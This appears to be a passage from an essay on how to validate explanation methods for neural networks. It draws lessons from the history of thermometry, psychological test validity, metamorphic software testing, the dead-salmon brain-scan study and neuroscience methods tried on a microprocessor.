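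This scale was quite different from the old one. According to the NYU notes, 200 degrees on the air thermometer was only about 180 on Thomson's scale, although the two agreed at 0 and 100. Thomson then changed the definition. James Joule had convinced him that an engine turns some of its heat into work, whereas Carnot had assumed that all the heat came out at the cold end. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out:

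T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If the engine takes in four units of heat from the boiler and releases three to the condenser, the boiler's absolute temperature is four-thirds of the condenser's. Once adjusted for the difference in zero points, this scale stays within about half a degree of the air thermometer up to 300 degrees.

Neither definition depended on a particular substance, so Thomson could not use that requirement to choose between them. He preferred the second partly because Joule had suggested a formula that would bring it close to Regnault's air thermometer. The air thermometer thus helped scientists choose the definition they later used to correct it.

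Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Joule and Thomson forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, and the small change in a real gas can be used to calculate how far a thermometer filled with that gas departs from the absolute scale. This calculation can work even though it uses readings from the thermometers it is supposed to correct. Suppose a thermometer reads 300 and theory says it is too low by a thousandth of the true temperature. Using 300 as a first guess gives a correction of 0.3, and using 300.3 gives a correction of 0.3003, so the second step changes the estimate by only 0.0003. The method would fail if these changes grew with each step, so scientists have to check that they shrink.

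Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to develop a better theory, and then use that theory to correct the standard.

Researchers could apply Regnault's test to explanations, and some methods would fail as mercury did. Ghosh and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on different amounts of text had similar scores but different features. Other methods would pass trivially, such as the plain gradient, which gives the same numbers every time. The principle of single value is less secure for explanations, because two different explanations of a network can both be right if they answer different questions. The largest difference is that research on explanations has no counterpart to Carnot's theory, which described an ideal engine without reference to any particular engine.

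### Validating a test of anxiety

Psychologists used to validate a test mainly by comparing it with an accepted criterion, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what to do when no criterion is good enough. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. A written test of rigidity whose result differed from this rating might be no worse than the rating.

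They proposed testing a whole set of predictions instead. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly people perform after electric shocks. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

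Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws connecting anxiety to sweating, tenseness and so on. They held that these laws define anxiety, so psychologists will know exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws involving it. Until then the definition is incomplete, but it is more than a list of ways a test can fail, because psychologists can also use the laws to predict what should happen.

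When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory, or the design of the experiment. Researchers can revise the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl required them to check the revision on new data, and warned that people who disagree about the theory cannot agree on the test. If one psychologist counts only physical assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that validates a test for one may invalidate it for the other. Two researchers would have the same problem if one wanted an attribution map to show the effect of small changes to an input and the other wanted it to show the input's total contribution.

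Their paper also suggests how to judge methods fitted to a test. If coaching raises children's scores on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the higher scores support the test, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. By this standard, Hsia and colleagues' wrapper was like coaching that raises only the scores, since it raised faithfulness scores without changing how the network handled ordinary reviews.

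Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put limits on a test's validity rather than simply judge it valid or invalid. Their method uses the square of a correlation, which is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity, so at most 84% can reflect it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36%.

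### Several traits and several methods

Two measures can agree because they share a flaw. To detect this, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. One of its examples measured intelligence and effort in 166 people, using both peer ratings and objective measures.

| | Intelligence (peers) | Effort (peers) | Intelligence (objective) |
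|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (peers) | 0.66 | | |
| Intelligence (objective) | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| Effort (objective) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Peer ratings correlate 0.46 with the objective measure for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. These figures alone could make the peer ratings look fairly good. But the peers' ratings of intelligence correlate just as strongly with objective effort as with objective intelligence. The two peer ratings also correlate 0.66 with each other, while the two objective measures correlate only 0.10. The peers probably had a general impression of each person that influenced both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect.

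Campbell and Fiske proposed that measures of the same trait by different methods should agree with each other more than with any measure of another trait. Most of the earlier data they examined did not meet this standard. In one well-known case, three parts of a test of social intelligence correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and often more strongly with parts of a test of general mental ability. These results therefore did not support treating social intelligence as a separate trait.

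The 2018 randomisation test resembles one part of Campbell and Fiske's comparison. A trained network and a random one are like two traits, and an attribution method should not produce similar maps for both. The other part, which is rarer in research on explanations, would require two very different methods to agree with each other about the same network more than either agrees with itself across networks. Even that would not be conclusive, because Campbell and Fiske acknowledged that a study can only show that a trait is distinct from the other traits it includes.

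### Borsboom's objection

A test's scores can correlate strongly with an attribute that the test does not measure. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) therefore proposed a simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They argued that other psychologists had concentrated on correlations and on how to gather evidence instead of on these two conditions.

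This rules out shoe size as a measure of reading ability, because learning to read does not make feet grow. It does not define anxiety or intelligence, though, and researchers still need evidence that the attribute exists. Researchers studying a network can test the causal part more easily than psychologists can, because they can change the network and see whether the explanation changes. But a causal link is not enough if they have misidentified the attribute. The dots scattered according to the sum of a network's weights depend causally on the weights, and would be a valid measure of that sum, but not of why the network produced a particular label.

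Psychologists still disagree about how to validate their tests. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that the criteria a measure has to meet are unclear, so even a reproducible result may be wrong because of a faulty measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, written for the 65th anniversary of Campbell and Fiske's method, reports that researchers have not agreed on how to specify its modern statistical versions.

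A lack of theory may be part of the reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova accepts Cronbach and Meehl's approach in principle, but objects that designers of questionnaires about happiness and well-being often avoid theorising about well-being and rely on what respondents think it is. The checks then become a technical exercise. The same could happen when a researcher runs a standard set of faithfulness scores without saying what the explanation is supposed to show.

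### Programs with unknown answers

Software testers normally run a program and compare its output with the right answer. They cannot do this if the program calculates something nobody knows, such as next week's weather. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable". In 1998 T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs for different inputs relate to each other as they should.

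For example, suppose a program should compute the variance of a list of numbers, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Even if we don't know the variance of a long list, we know it should stay the same if we reorder the numbers, add 10 to each, or write the whole list twice. If we double every number, the variance should become four times as large. Here is what these four checks would find if we planted five different faults in the program and ran it on the list 1, 3, 8.

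| Planted fault | Reorder | Add 10 | Double | Repeat list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the last number | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Divides by one less than the number of items | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Forgets to subtract the mean | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Takes the square root of the answer | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Returns twice the variance | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

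Together the checks catch four of the five faults, although no single check catches more than two. One known answer catches the fifth, because the variance of 1 and 3 is 1 and a program with that fault would return 2. But a program that squares the average distance from the mean would pass all four checks and also get this answer right. It would be wrong for 0, 0, 3, returning about 1.8 instead of 2.

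In 2014 Huai Liu and colleagues reported larger experiments in which a small, varied set of relations detected planted faults about as well as comparing the output with the right answer. Testers with little training could come up with suitable relations. Variety mattered more than the number of relations, as it does in the table. For example, a check that adds 20 would be unlikely to find anything that a check that adds 10 had missed.

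Metamorphic testing also finds real faults. In a 2014 study of compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a computer, Vu Le and colleagues took programs and deleted or changed code that did not run on a given input. Each changed program should still have produced the same output for that input, so a different output meant the compiler was at fault. This method led to 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

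Researchers have tested attribution methods in a similar way. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it out. They argued that the explanation should stay the same because the network's output does. Suppose a network computes 3x, and x is 2, so the output is 6. If we add 10 to the input, the adjusted network computes 3x − 30 and still outputs 6. The gradient is 3 for both networks, but the gradient multiplied by the input is 6 for the first and 36 for the second, so multiplying the gradient by the input fails the test.

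A defender could reply that the method measures how much the output changes when the input goes from zero to its current value. That change is 6 for the first network and 36 for the second, so both scores are right. Software testers rarely face this dispute because they have a specification. They may not know the variance of a particular list, but they know what variance is, and each relation follows from the definition. Metamorphic testing makes up for missing answers, but research on explanations also lacks a specification from which to derive the relations.

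### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They asked it, as they would a human volunteer, what emotion the people were feeling. Using a common method of analysis, they found parts of the salmon's brain that were more active while the photographs were on display.

The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tested each of the 8,064 voxels separately. Each had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing active by luck, so about eight false results were expected. The researchers found 16. When they corrected for the number of tests, none remained. The simplest correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.000006 for each voxel.

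Researchers already knew about these corrections, but many published studies did not use them. The salmon study made that omission hard to defend. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, it contributed to a wider re-examination of brain imaging, in which later studies found problems that the corrections did not solve.

Some of those problems were in the corrections themselves. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues took scans of healthy people at rest, randomly split them into groups and compared the groups as if they had done different tasks. About 5% of these comparisons should have found a difference, but widely used software with some common settings found one in up to 70%. The software relied on a wrong assumption about how noise in nearby voxels is related. This was a null test of the statistics, much as random networks provide null tests of explanations.

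Different choices in the analysis also led to different conclusions. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported on 70 teams that had tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way, and they disagreed about several of the hypotheses.

Even a real difference in activity can be hard to interpret. Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of tasks that cause fear and 40% of other tasks, and a tenth of all tasks cause fear. If the region is active, the chance that the person is afraid is

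0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36) ≈ 18%.

Inferring fear from the activity alone would usually be a mistake. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help, because the activity is real but the researcher has misinterpreted it. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes between similar problems in neural network research. Statistical corrections can deal with chance results, but not with a measure that doesn't match the claim or with several explanations that fit equally well.

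### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The salmon study tested whether a method could find something where there was nothing to find. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording instead tested popular neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. An accurate simulation let them record the state of all 3,510 transistors. They used three video games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

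Neuroscientists often study what people or animals can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording tried this method on transistors, disabling each one in turn and checking whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Each transistor does a small part of a general job, such as adding two numbers, that one game needs when it starts and another does not, so a researcher would be wrong to call the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong the "Donkey Kong transistors".

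Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of a few transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, although the chip has no transistors for detecting brightness. Methods that look for the main patterns across all the recordings did find some real signals, such as the chip's clock. But none of the methods revealed how the chip works, which an engineer would describe in terms of logic gates, registers that store numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic.

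Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain is very different from a chip. People designed the chip with clearly separated parts, and it has little of the brain's ability to compensate for damage. Poor results on the chip therefore don't prove that the methods fail on brains, but they do show that recording everything is not enough. This is especially relevant to neural networks, because researchers can record every activation and disable any component.

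The methods could be judged in this study because engineers already agreed on what it means to understand a chip. They had learned this from designing chips, not from the neuroscientists' tests. The networks in InterpBench also have known circuits because people designed them, but ordinary networks have no designer who could describe their parts. The salmon and chip studies did not give neuroscientists a definition of a correct explanation of the brain.

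### Standards, independent methods and theory

Scientists needed something repeatable before they could discover that thermometers disagreed. Boiling water was less reliable than it seemed. Granados Mateo describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. At normal pressure, this water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually adopted the temperature of steam at a specified pressure as a standard, which was easier to reproduce and didn't require them to know what temperature was first. A fixed collection of networks could similarly let researchers who study explanations check whether a result holds elsewhere, even if nobody knows the correct explanation of each network.

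Where no familiar thermometer worked, scientists compared independent methods. To measure the freezing point of mercury, Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. They all gave about −40°C. A gas, a liquid and an electric circuit are unlikely to have the same error by chance. Tests of explanations are often much more alike, since many delete part of the input and measure the output. Agreement between a state swap and a proof from the weights would be better evidence than agreement between two deletion tests.

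But independent methods can agree only if they measure the same thing, and we need some theory to know when to expect agreement. Carnot's theory connected temperature to heat and work, so Thomson could define temperature without relying on a particular substance. A list of every way thermometers had failed would not have contained that connection. Psychologists have collected far more correlations than Regnault had readings, but their theories rarely predict exactly how large a correlation should be, so a wrong theory is harder to rule out.

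Philosophers disagree about what thermometry's success shows. Some conclude from its circular history that measurements can only be more or less consistent with each other, and do not reveal facts independent of human interests. Isaac (2018), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that successful measurement still gives limited but true knowledge of stable points in the world. On that view, the repeated corrections converged because those stable points exist.

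That may not be true of every concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects to measure on a single scale. Someone allocating food aid and someone studying social exclusion may need different measures of poverty, and neither measure is the true one. If "correct explanation" is a concept of this kind, researchers will need one definition for finding the inputs that affect an output, another for describing the algorithm, and perhaps others for debugging or control.
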